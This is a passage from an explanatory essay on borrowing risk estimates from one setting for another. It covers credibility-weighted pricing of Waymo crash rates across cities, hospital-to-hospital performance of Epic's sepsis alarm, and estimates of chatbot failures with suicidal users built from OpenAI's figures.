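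Blending does worse when the local record is extreme. After 12 crashes in 2 million miles, the formula gives 1.84 crashes per million miles, although the fleet's own rate is 6. Fewer than one in 50,000 fleets that really belonged to this class would have a record this bad. The insurer should conclude that this fleet is different and stop averaging, as Kyburg's rule would require.

### The Bayesian version

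The formula is also a shortcut for a Bayesian calculation like the one for the clinic's chatbot. If the starting distribution of possible true rates is a gamma distribution (a common choice for quantities that can't be negative) with a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.1, the updated mean is exactly 1.04. The Bayesian calculation also gives a 95% probability that the true rate is between about 0.5 and 1.8.

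In a hierarchical Bayesian model, crashes vary around each fleet's true rate, and the true rates vary around the class average. The model estimates the average and the spread of the true rates from all the fleets together, instead of treating them as known. With few fleets, the spread is very uncertain. Even if an insurer knew the true rates of four fleets exactly, and those rates followed a normal distribution, the 95% interval for *a* would cover a more than fortyfold range, compared with a 25-fold range for *k* in the table.

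Both versions assume that the fleets are exchangeable, meaning that a forecaster who hasn't seen their records has no reason to expect any one of them to be more dangerous than another. Their true rates may still differ. If the new fleet will operate on icy roads and the others never have, it isn't exchangeable with them, and the class average is the wrong starting point.

### Waymo's crashes in four cities

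Jang (2026) applies these methods to Waymo in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a driverless system is meant to work. The data cover 648 crashes that Waymo reported to federal regulators between June 2025 and April 2026, including minor ones and those that weren't Waymo's fault. Rates are per million miles.

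| City | Crashes | Million miles | Own rate | Z | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

These weights imply a *k* of about 56 million miles, so even Phoenix's record counts for less than half of its own estimate. *k* is so high because Jang measured the variation within each city across quarters and software versions, and crash rates differed between these far more than they would if crashes were independent. If independent crashes were the only source of variation within a city, the same totals would give a *k* of about 0.7 million miles. Austin's weight would then be 0.91, and its estimate would be 9.7 instead of 6.1.

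Austin's rate is probably too high, so it helps that the estimate gives it little weight. Crash reports don't include mileage, so Jang divided Waymo's total among the cities according to their shares of all miles driven through December 2025. Austin was growing quickly, so its share of recent miles was larger than its share of all miles. Its fleet had driven about half a million miles by the end of 2024, nearly 11 million a year later and 21 million by June 2026. At a steady pace between those dates, it would have driven about 13 million miles in the study period, not the 7.3 million Jang estimated. Austin's rate would then be about 5.8, close to the overall average of 5.6.

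An insurer would also need claims data, because many crashes never lead to a claim. Jang cites a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo that found 11 liability claims in 25.3 million miles, or 0.43 per million. At that rate, the 7.3 million Austin miles in the table would produce about three claims. The model also covers only how often crashes happen, but a premium depends on what they cost too.

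### Borrowing from similar cities

The standard formula gives equal weight to miles from every other city, while Jang gives more weight to miles from cities that resemble the new one. A neural network compares small areas by their roads, land use, population, commuting and fatal crashes, and learns to place areas with similar human crash rates close together. Averaging over each city's areas gives a similarity score between 0 and 1 for every pair of cities. Boston scores 0.87 with San Francisco, and Denver scores 0.76 with Austin and 0.74 with Phoenix.

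Suppose there is only one known city, and let α be the amount by which its crash rate, on a logarithmic scale, departs from what the rest of the model predicts. For a new city with similarity *s* to the known one, the expected departure is *s*α, with standard deviation σ√(1 − *s*²), where σ is the usual spread between cities. At a similarity of 0.87, the expected departure is 87% of the known city's, and the standard deviation is about half what it would be without data from that city. At a similarity of 0.5, the standard deviation is only 13% lower. With several known cities, the model combines their departures and accounts for the similarities between them, so two near-identical cities don't count twice.

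Jang tested this by hiding each of the four cities in turn and predicting its crashes from the other three. The similarity scores didn't help. The total log-likelihood, where a number closer to zero is better, was −30.2 with them and −28.2 when the model treated the cities as exchangeable. Jang calculates that detecting an advantage over a simpler measure of similarity would take about 12 cities, assuming the learned scores are correct.

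A model that gave every city the same rate scored much worse, at −133.2. The abstract says that partial pooling beat "no pooling", but this losing model pooled everything. Most of the gap in scores comes from Phoenix, which had 134 crashes, while the other three cities' combined rate would predict about 345. The hierarchical models allow for differences between cities, so their predicted range for Phoenix was wide and the low count reduced their scores only a little. They scored better mainly because of that wide range, so the test is weaker evidence that their central estimates were better.

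Jang also forecasts crash rates for three cities outside the data:

| City | Median forecast | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Miami | 0.68 | 0.05 to 11.3 |
| Denver | 0.98 | 0.20 to 3.9 |
| Boston | 1.18 | 0.14 to 8.3 |

The medians for Miami, Denver and Boston are all less than half the rate in Phoenix, the safest of the four known cities, and nothing about the three cities explains the gap. They are probably too low because Jang's formula for a new city leaves out the effect of the software version. In the fitted model, the main version raises the crash rate about sixfold. Including that effect would put the medians at roughly 4 to 7, in line with the cities where Waymo already drives. An insurer who used the published medians could charge about a sixth of the right premium.

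### Is the new city exchangeable with the old ones?

Denver has the narrowest interval of the three because its streets resemble those of Austin and Phoenix. But Denver gets heavy snow, and Austin and Phoenix get very little. The similarity score doesn't include weather, and the rest of the model covers rain and fog but not snow, so Denver's interval is narrow even though the data don't cover its winters.

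Adjusting for known differences between cities can make them exchangeable again, if there are enough cities to estimate the adjustments. Jang's model estimates six such adjustments, for road types, intersections, traffic signals, rain, fog and night driving, from only four cities. The standard deviation of each adjustment was 0.5 before the data were included and 0.34 to 0.47 afterwards, so the data reduced the uncertainty very little.

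An insurer can use the new fleet's own crashes to check whether the class rate fits, but this takes time. In the invented example, only about 4% of fleets in the class would have five or more crashes in their first 2 million miles, so an insurer might treat five as a warning. But a fleet with twice the class's crash rate would reach five only about 22% of the time, so the insurer would usually miss the difference and keep using the class rate.

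### When an update changes the driver

An insurer can treat last year's record of a human driver as evidence about this year, because people's driving changes slowly. A software update can change how a whole robotaxi fleet drives overnight. Suppose the invented fleet has driven 32 million miles at 2.0 crashes per million, which gives an estimate of 1.76, and then installs a major update. The estimate stays at 1.76 if the insurer keeps the whole record and drops back to 0.8 if the insurer discards it. Discarding the record also gives any operator with a bad history a reason to describe its next patch as a major update.

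A compromise is to give old miles less weight. If each old mile counts as a quarter of a mile, the fleet has 8 million effective miles and an estimate of 1.40. The right weight depends on how much past updates changed the crash rate. The class rate needs the same adjustment, since it also comes from older software.

Jang's model rightly includes an effect for each software version, but the public data aren't good enough to estimate those effects reliably. One version accounts for about 99% of the crashes, and the model estimates that it crashes about 14 and 16 times as often as the other two. Differences that large probably come from how the study assigned miles to versions, because Waymo's public totals don't separate miles by version.

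### One fault in every vehicle

The derivation of Z assumed that chance errors average out over a long enough distance. They don't if every car has the same fault. Waymo's November 2026 recalls, for example, covered all of its driverless vehicles. If *u* is the variance that comes from such shared events, the expected squared error of the fleet's own record is *v*/*n* + *u*, and the weight becomes

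Z = *a*/(*a* + *u* + *v*/*n*).

More miles reduce *v*/*n* but leave *u* unchanged. If *u* is as large as *a*, Z can't exceed one half, however far the fleet drives in a year. Only more years of driving, which give shared faults new chances to appear, would justify a higher Z.

Shared faults also make a good record misleading. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses that use the same AI model (the numbers are again invented). Each year, each business has a 0.5% chance of a claim of its own, and there is a 0.5% chance that a fault in the model causes a claim at all 1,000. The insurer should expect an average of ten claims a year. But there is a 95% chance that no shared fault occurs in ten years. In that case the record will average about five claims a year, and a premium set to cover ten will look too high until a shared fault causes 1,000 claims in one year.

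*Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a miscalibrated AI inspection system that approves an entire defective production run, causing thousands of identical claims. A single fault can also cause claims at many companies. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80% of the market for the models on which businesses build their AI products. The report recommends that insurers exclude losses caused by failures at those suppliers, but concedes that without detailed logs, it may be impossible to tell whether the supplier's model or the customer's set-up was at fault.

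*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It found no product publicly offered as cover for one model supplier's failure affecting many insurers' customers.

### Insurance for other AI systems

Insurers of driverless cars know how far the cars have driven. In almost every other use of AI, nobody counts the opportunities for harm, as Santoro (2026) points out in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*. Without that count, an insurer doesn't know *n* and so can't calculate Z.

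Many insurers have responded by trying to exclude AI from their policies. In January 2026 Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the broadest stops general liability policies from covering bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, went further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover company directors, professional errors and fiduciaries. It applies even when a customer fails to identify AI content made by someone else. Leung and colleagues list AIG, Great American, Cincinnati Financial, Frederick Mutual and Philadelphia among the insurers that have filed their own exclusions.

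An insurer that files an AI exclusion may not use it. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the Big “I”, an American association of insurance agents, describes filed forms as a "back-pocket tool" that underwriters apply case by case. Seven insurers made over 60% of the AI exclusion filings it discusses, and Liberty Mutual and AXA alone made almost 28%. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the standard exclusions, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. *RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) reports a RAND study of insurers' filings, which found that most insurers have taken no position. Their policies may therefore cover AI losses that nobody has priced.

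A smaller group explicitly sells cover for AI. Munich Re has insured guarantees of AI models' performance since 2018, and its subsidiary HSB launched a policy for small businesses in March 2026. Armilla offers liability cover of up to $25 million, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million. For driverless vehicles, the broker Marsh and the Lloyd's insurer Apollo announced a programme for Uber in March 2026. AXA is in both groups, since its AXA XL division has sold a generative AI extension to cyber policies since 2024. This list, from Leung and colleagues, reflects what insurers advertise, and they warn that actual contracts may cover less.

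None of these insurers has much loss data. Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, reports that businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk in a survey by the insurer Allianz, but it isn't among the top 20 causes in claims data. Allianz says most AI losses are recorded under other headings, such as cyber or product liability, and most insurers can't yet track them. Public records don't supply the missing data. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Companies that merely use AI, the customers most brokers serve, barely appear in it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds that public incident databases rarely give the cost of an incident in dollars.

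That report, whose lead author works for AIUC, proposes pricing insurance for AI agents as severity × probability × usage. Insurers would estimate severity partly from similar mistakes by human employees, and usage from data such as the number of requests a business sends to a model. Harbor, a startup that raised $10 million in October 2026, plans to monitor every AI agent a client runs and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Such monitoring could supply the missing *n*.

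The report proposes estimating probability from tests of the client's own system until there are enough claims. It cites nuclear power as evidence that insurers can estimate risk with little data. Early nuclear insurers put the rate of serious accidents at about one in 400 reactor-years, which later experience showed to be the right order of magnitude. A government report of the time put it at one in 20,000.

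An estimate accurate only to an order of magnitude still leaves a wide margin of error for a premium. OpenAI's simulations of GPT-5.4 had a median error of about 1.5-fold, and an insurer whose premiums were too low by that factor would probably lose money. In credibility terms, a test result takes the place of the class rate, and its weight should depend on how closely earlier tests predicted later claims, which insurers can't measure until they have the claims.

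## A sepsis alarm in hospitals where it was not developed

Hospitals can check an AI system better than insurers can because they keep a record of every patient, including those who come to no harm. Many use software to monitor those records for sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs and needs early treatment. Epic Systems makes one of the most widely used sepsis alarms and has about 41% of the American market for hospital record systems.

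Epic released the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. Every 15 minutes, a logistic regression turns each patient's record into a score from 0 to 100, and staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. Epic's accuracy figures came from three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to *All models are local* (2023). Any other hospital that relied on these figures was making a direct inference from those three systems.

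### What Michigan found

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model's accuracy at the University of Michigan's health system. They looked back at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, and found an AUROC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (6.6%). At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), even though it set off alerts in 18% of all stays.

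Epic told Fierce Healthcare that hospitals have to tune the alarm before using it, and that Michigan's threshold was relatively low (*Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*). A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts but missed more cases. It couldn't have changed the AUROC, which measures performance across all possible thresholds.

A better defence is that the two sides were measuring different things. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, acknowledged in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that they and Epic defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) found that a later version of the model had an AUROC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 for the same patients,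 depending on which of three standard definitions was used. A hospital that borrows a developer's figure therefore has to check both that its patients are similar and that it defines the outcome in the same way.

### Nine hospitals in one network

Figures from neighbouring hospitals may be a poor guide to how well the alarm will perform at a given hospital. Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) tested the first version in nine hospitals of a single network, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022 (*Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). The AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, with all nine hospitals below Epic's range.

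The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to tell apart from a very sick patient's other illnesses.

That is plausible, but nine hospitals is a small sample. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists the results individually. Calculated from these results, the correlation between sepsis prevalence and AUROC is about −0.8. Most of that correlation comes from two hospitals where 12% of encounters involved sepsis and the AUROCs were 0.54 and 0.56. Among the other seven, the correlation is only about −0.2.

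Patel and colleagues combined these nine results with two from Michigan and got an average AUROC of 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70. This interval is for the average, so a hospital that used it to predict its own result would be far too confident. Five of the eleven results lie outside it. Based on the spread of the eleven results, a rough 95% range for one more hospital would be 0.50 to 0.79, which is from no better than chance to about as good as Epic reported.

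### Rarer sepsis, more false alerts

Some differences between hospitals are predictable without any new test of the alarm. Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that set off an alert, and specificity is the share of stays without sepsis that don't. If a fraction *p* of stays involve sepsis, then

share of alerts that are correct = sensitivity × *p* ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)].

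At Michigan, sensitivity was 33% and specificity 83%. The table keeps both fixed and changes only how common sepsis is. The 4% and 12% rows roughly match the lowest and highest sepsis rates in the nine-hospital network.

| Stays with sepsis | Correct alerts per 1,000 stays | False alerts per 1,000 stays | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7 | 167 | 96% |
| 4% | 13 | 163 | 93% |
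| 6.6% (Michigan) | 22 | 159 | 88% |
| 12% | 40 | 150 | 79% |

In every row, an alert multiplies the odds of sepsis by 0.33/0.17, or about 1.9, but the odds start lower where sepsis is rare. A hospital that knows its own sepsis rate can therefore adjust another hospital's false-alert figure with a simple calculation.

Dutta and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States. The AUROC was almost the same in its academic hospitals (0.88), its community hospitals (0.90) and its two "critical access" hospitals (0.89), which are small and mostly rural. But sepsis occurred in 3.9% of encounters in the academic hospitals, 2.3% in the community hospitals and 0.9% in the critical access hospitals. At a threshold that caught 82% of sepsis cases across the system and raised false alerts in 19% of other encounters,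 about 15% of alerts would be correct in the academic hospitals and under 4% in the critical access hospitals, because sepsis was rarer there.

### When the alarm itself works differently

The correction fails if sensitivity or specificity differs between groups of patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 31,951 stays at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine, near Boston. Overall, sensitivity was 62% and specificity 87.6%. Sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34 (7.0% against 0.7%), so the formula predicts that about 27% of alerts would be correct for the older group and 3% for the younger. In fact, 14% were correct for the older group and 23% for the younger. Specificity was 99% in the younger group and only 68% in the older, presumably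 because many older patients show signs of illness in the model's input data whether or not they have sepsis.

A hospital with mostly elderly patients would therefore be wrong to adjust the Tufts figures only for its sepsis rate. It would do better to start from the results for older patients, as the specificity rule recommends.

The share of alerts that are correct can also mislead, because a worse alarm can have a higher share where sepsis is more common. Suppose that two hospitals in the nine-hospital network both set their thresholds so that 17% of stays without sepsis trigger an alert, and that scores follow normal curves of equal spread. The alarm would catch only 21% of sepsis cases at the first hospital, where its AUROC is 0.54, and 45% at the second, where its AUROC is 0.72. But sepsis is three times as common at the first hospital, so 14% of its alerts would be correct, compared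 with 10% at the second.

The alarm's performance can also change over time. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched it off because COVID-19 was causing so many false alerts, according to *Defining Replicability of Prediction Rules* (2023). Alerts jumped across 24 hospitals that spring, even though cancelled operations had left them with fewer patients, as Piatek reports in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Fever doesn't indicate sepsis as reliably in COVID-19 patients as it did in the patients whose records Epic used to train the model. The sensitivity and specificity measured before the pandemic were therefore no longer good evidence of how well the alarm worked, and adjusting for the sepsis rate would not have fixed this.

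The first version also used antibiotic orders to calculate its score, a weakness that a hospital could easily overlook. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the score rises, and the model appears to have predicted what the doctor already thought. When researchers used only data from before patients received treatment or tests, the model was no more accurate than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024).

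*Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) proposes matching as a way to tell whether a model does poorly at a new hospital because the mix of patients is different or because the model itself is failing. Researchers pick out the patients at the new hospital who most resemble those in the development data and test the model on them. If it does well, the mix of patients probably explains the poor overall result. If it does badly, something else has changed, such as how the hospital records its data. In the paper's tests, errors grew as patients became less like those in the development data, but by much more at some hospitals than at others.

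### The revised model

Epic released the second version in 2022. It uses a large set of decision trees instead of the regression, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 health care organisations still ran the first version.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had each tuned the new version locally. They set the threshold at each site so that the alarm caught 60% of sepsis cases. The values in the "predicted" column below are calculated only from Michigan's sensitivity and specificity and how common sepsis was at each of the other sites.

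| Health system | AUROC | Encounters with sepsis | Threshold | Correct alerts, predicted | Correct alerts, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | – | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 19% | 26% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 11% | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 6% | 20% |

MetroHealth had less than half as much sepsis as Michigan, but a larger share of its alerts were correct because the model worked better there. Wong, Currey and colleagues think the model is better at detecting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive at the emergency department than sepsis that develops in hospital, which is more common at Michigan and Oregon.

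The new version beat the old one at all four sites, where the old one had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84. But the figures leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using their scores. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases. If we count them as missed, the alarm caught about 42% of cases there, not 60%.

It is unclear how much the local tuning helped. Dutta and colleagues suggest that local training explains why their AUROC of 0.89 matched Epic's own results. But Tuttle and colleagues got 0.86 from the untuned version, well within the range of the four tuned sites. None of these studies tested the effect of tuning directly by running both versions on the same patients.

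The new version also seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. Its AUROC at the four sites was still 0.80 to 0.90 when measured before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, however, it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues used only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors often request when they suspect sepsis. That result is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that performance didn't drop significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis.

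### Can a small hospital check for itself?

Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run an alarm silently before using it, producing scores that staff don't see. This is also a better test of its predictions, because live alerts may prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics. Common definitions of sepsis include those orders, so the alarm can help create the cases it appears to predict.

*All models are local* goes further and argues that repeated testing at each hospital should replace external validation (testing at hospitals other than the developer's). *Beyond One-Time Validation* (2024) also calls for regular reassessment, because a model that suits a hospital today may not later, as happened with COVID-19.

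American rules largely leave local testing to the hospitals. As Santoro described them in April 2026, the federal rules on AI in health care are about disclosure, and require descriptions of the training data and of how bias is managed. A pending proposal, HTI-5, would remove some of those disclosures.

The case for testing is easy to make at a large hospital, but a small one may not have enough patients. The two critical access hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' study averaged 51 sepsis cases each in five and a half months. If an alarm caught 60% of 51 cases, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from roughly 47% to 73%. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points either way would require about 370 cases, which one of these hospitals would need more than three years to collect. Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters to tune the second version, and collecting those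 would take almost as long.

False alerts are much quicker to measure, because nearly every encounter provides evidence about them. One of these hospitals sees about 1,000 patients a month, enough to estimate the false-alert rate to within two or three percentage points. For sensitivity, it can then rely mainly on estimates from larger hospitals with similar patients and give its own few sepsis cases a small weight, as an insurer does with a short claims history.

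A month's silent run would also withhold few useful warnings. At the threshold described earlier, the hospital would forgo alerts for seven or eight patients with sepsis and learn whether its staff could cope with about 190 false alerts. The larger burden is staff time, because somebody has to match the model's inputs to the hospital's records, decide what counts as sepsis and analyse the results. Patel and colleagues tell hospitals to budget for this but give no figure. The critical access hospitals at Mass General Brigham could share that work with seven larger hospitals, as well as a model trained on about 250,000 encounters. An independent hospital of the same size can't, and would probably need a neighbouring hospital or Epic to do the analysis.

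### Three ways to count exposure

A hospital that wants to know how often its alarm leads to harm must also choose a unit of exposure. Santoro lists three candidates: each output of the model, each decision in which a clinician responds to a recommendation, and each patient encounter in which the system is active.

Suppose that Michigan and MetroHealth each had three harmed patients per 1,000 encounters. This number is invented, but the exposures below come from Wong, Currey and colleagues' results, on the assumption that every encounter had the median number of scores and each encounter with an alert was one decision.

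| Unit of exposure | Michigan | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|
| Patient encounters | 3 in 1,000 (0.3%) | 3 in 1,000 (0.3%) |
| Assisted decisions | 3 in 190 (1.6%) | 3 in 50 (6%) |
| Model outputs | 3 in 93,000 (0.003%) | 3 in 11,000 (0.03%) |

The two hospitals are equally safe per encounter, but MetroHealth looks about four times as dangerous as Michigan per decision and eight times per output. Michigan's patients stay longer and accumulate more scores, nearly all of which go unread. A vendor could make almost any alarm appear safer per output by recalculating the score every five minutes instead of every 15.

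Of the three, decisions are closest to the point where the alarm affects care, but most record systems don't log them. Counting decisions also leaves out an important kind of failure, missed cases, because when the alarm misses a case there is no recommendation and so no assisted decision to count. None of Michigan's 1,709 missed cases would appear in that denominator.

The choice also affects the ratio of false alerts to correct ones. Tuttle and colleagues found six false alerts for every correct one when they counted each hospital stay once, and 24 when they counted individual predictions. The second figure is closer to what a nurse experiences during a shift.

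### Missed alerts and harmed patients

A missed alert harms a patient only if staff also miss the sepsis, or treat it late, and the patient is worse off as a result. Of the 1,709 patients whose sepsis the alarm missed at Michigan, 60% still received antibiotics in time, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. That leaves about 680 whom neither the alarm nor the doctors caught in time. Some of them will have recovered as well as they would have with timely treatment, so the number harmed is smaller.

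Most correct alerts didn't help either. The alarm flagged 843 patients with sepsis, but only 183 of them had not received timely antibiotics. It flagged 21% of the about 870 patients who got their antibiotics late and 17% of the stays without sepsis, so it was hardly better than chance at identifying the patients who most needed a warning.

False alerts can also cause harm by leading to unnecessary antibiotics and tests, and by making staff more likely to ignore later alerts. Researchers would have to compare patients treated with and without the alarm to find its net effect. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study of Epic's model that showed a possible improvement for patients. In that study, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced the alert. But staff who look harder for sepsis also diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate among diagnosed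 patients even if no lives are saved.

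## Chatbots and users at risk of self-harm

A chatbot company sees only what people type, so it may never learn what happened to someone who wrote about suicide and then closed the app, whereas a hospital can find out what happened to a patient after an alarm failed. Chatbot companies also publish little of what they see. Anyone estimating how many vulnerable users a particular chatbot has, and how well it responds to them, usually has to use figures for another chatbot, most often ChatGPT.

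### OpenAI's 0.15%

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the technology newsletter Platformer put the number at 1.2 million people a week.

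To get the figure, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of the warning signs, had outside clinicians review them, and used an automated system to look for those signs in real conversations. Such conversations are so rare that small detection errors can greatly distort the estimate. For example, if 0.10% of users really had them, and the system caught 80% of these users and wrongly flagged 0.07% of everyone else, it would flag 0.15% of users in total, and nearly half of those would be false alarms. OpenAI says it accepts some false alarms to miss fewer people, but doesn't say whether it corrected the 0.15% for them. It warns that its estimates may change substantially.

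The figure also covers only a single week. Over a year, the share of users who have these conversations could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people have them every week, to 7.8% (52 times as high), if different people have them each week. OpenAI's announcement doesn't show where in that range the true share falls.

Platformer cites an estimate that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. Because the figure covers only thoughts, in one age group in one country over one year, it can't show whether ChatGPT's users are at more or less risk than other people. But it does mean that any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal.

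### Newer figures

Nearly a year later, NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) still used the October 2025 data to estimate that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. ChatGPT had changed by then. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI added Trusted Contact, an optional feature meant to connect users in crisis with someone they know.

OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT in October 2026. Teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average, and under 2% use it for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). These figures don't measure risk, and an earlier post, OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), describes safeguards for teenagers but doesn't estimate how many need them.

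Other companies' figures are hard to compare with OpenAI's. Anthropic has published how often Claude responds appropriately in tests about suicide, but that report doesn't give the share of users at risk. Its study of emotional support drew on about 4.5 million Claude conversations from April 2025, so it counts conversations rather than weekly users. Google had released no comparable figure for Gemini as of May 2026, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*.

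### From ChatGPT to every chatbot

In that paper, Isaak Mengesha and colleagues use OpenAI's figures to estimate how often all chatbots together fail Americans who are at risk. They begin with a "monitoring question", which specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count, and over what period. Their question is in how many conversations per calendar year a US user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages, or fails to discourage, such thoughts or behaviour.

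No source answers this directly, so Mengesha and colleagues combined several partial ones:

1. They took ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide (140 million in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025) and drew straight lines between the known points.
2. They assumed that 18% of these users were American.
3. They divided by ChatGPT's share of traffic to chatbots, which fell to about 60% over the two years. This gave 34 million American users of all chatbots in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
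4. They applied the 0.15% rate to every week and added up the results, which gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
5. They multiplied each month's conversations by the share of undesired replies in OpenAI's tests. They took this to be 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The totals were about 2.4 million conversations with an undesired reply in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

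The calculation applies the 0.15%, a single estimate from October 2025, to every month since January 2024, to Americans as well as the whole world, and to every chatbot. The threefold rise in relevant conversations therefore reflects only the rise in the number of users. The fall in the share of undesired replies comes entirely from tests of OpenAI's models. The only information the calculation includes about other companies' chatbots is their share of web traffic.

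The rate also covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the question includes anyone who seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Judging by this difference alone, 12 million is probably too low.

### More harm in total, less per conversation

Undesired replies rose by a factor of about 1.7 and relevant conversations by a factor of 3, so the rate per relevant conversation fell 44%, from 0.60 to 0.33. The paper inverts the fraction when it prints the ratio as 3/1.7 = 0.55. The correct ratio is 1.7/3, or about 0.56 when calculated from the unrounded factors.

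Mengesha and colleagues call this combination "mitigating", meaning more people are exposed but each exposure does less harm. If the harm per conversation had risen too, the category would have been "escalating". To allow for error, they assumed each harm total could be wrong by a factor of two and each conversation total by a factor of 1.5, and drew random values within those margins. The draws gave mitigating a weight of 58.6%, unclassifiable 31.6% and escalating 9.8%.

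Those error margins alone would give weights of about 82% for mitigating, 14% for escalating and 4% for unclassifiable, so the published weights are more cautious than the stated assumptions seem to require. In both versions, mitigating is about six times as likely as escalating.

Undesired replies fell sharply during 2025, which the annual totals don't show. In a month-by-month version of the estimate, about four-fifths of that year's undesired replies came before August. The last three months had only about 120,000 a month, compared with an average of 200,000 in 2024. On these assumptions, total harm was higher in 2025 than in 2024, but monthly harm had fallen below its 2024 average by the end of the year. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within one period.

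That late fall depends on the drop from 60% to 8%, a reduction of 87%. Clinicians who graded replies for OpenAI found a smaller improvement, with 52% fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. The clinicians and the automated graders may have scored different conversations, so both results could be right. But if the 60% is right and the share fell by only 52% from August 2025, it ended the year at 29%. The 2025 total would then be about 5.2 million, and harm per conversation would have fallen by about 29% instead of 44%. At the end of 2025 there would have been about twice as many undesired replies a month as in 2024, rather than fewer.

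### Hard tests and ordinary conversations

OpenAI chose its test conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Applying those rates to all conversations about suicide probably overstates the harm, just as difficult prompts greatly overstated GPT-5.4's rate of harassment.

The table shows how much this could matter. It relies on two invented assumptions: that ordinary conversations about suicide get an undesired reply 2% of the time in both years, and that only some conversations are as hard as the tests.

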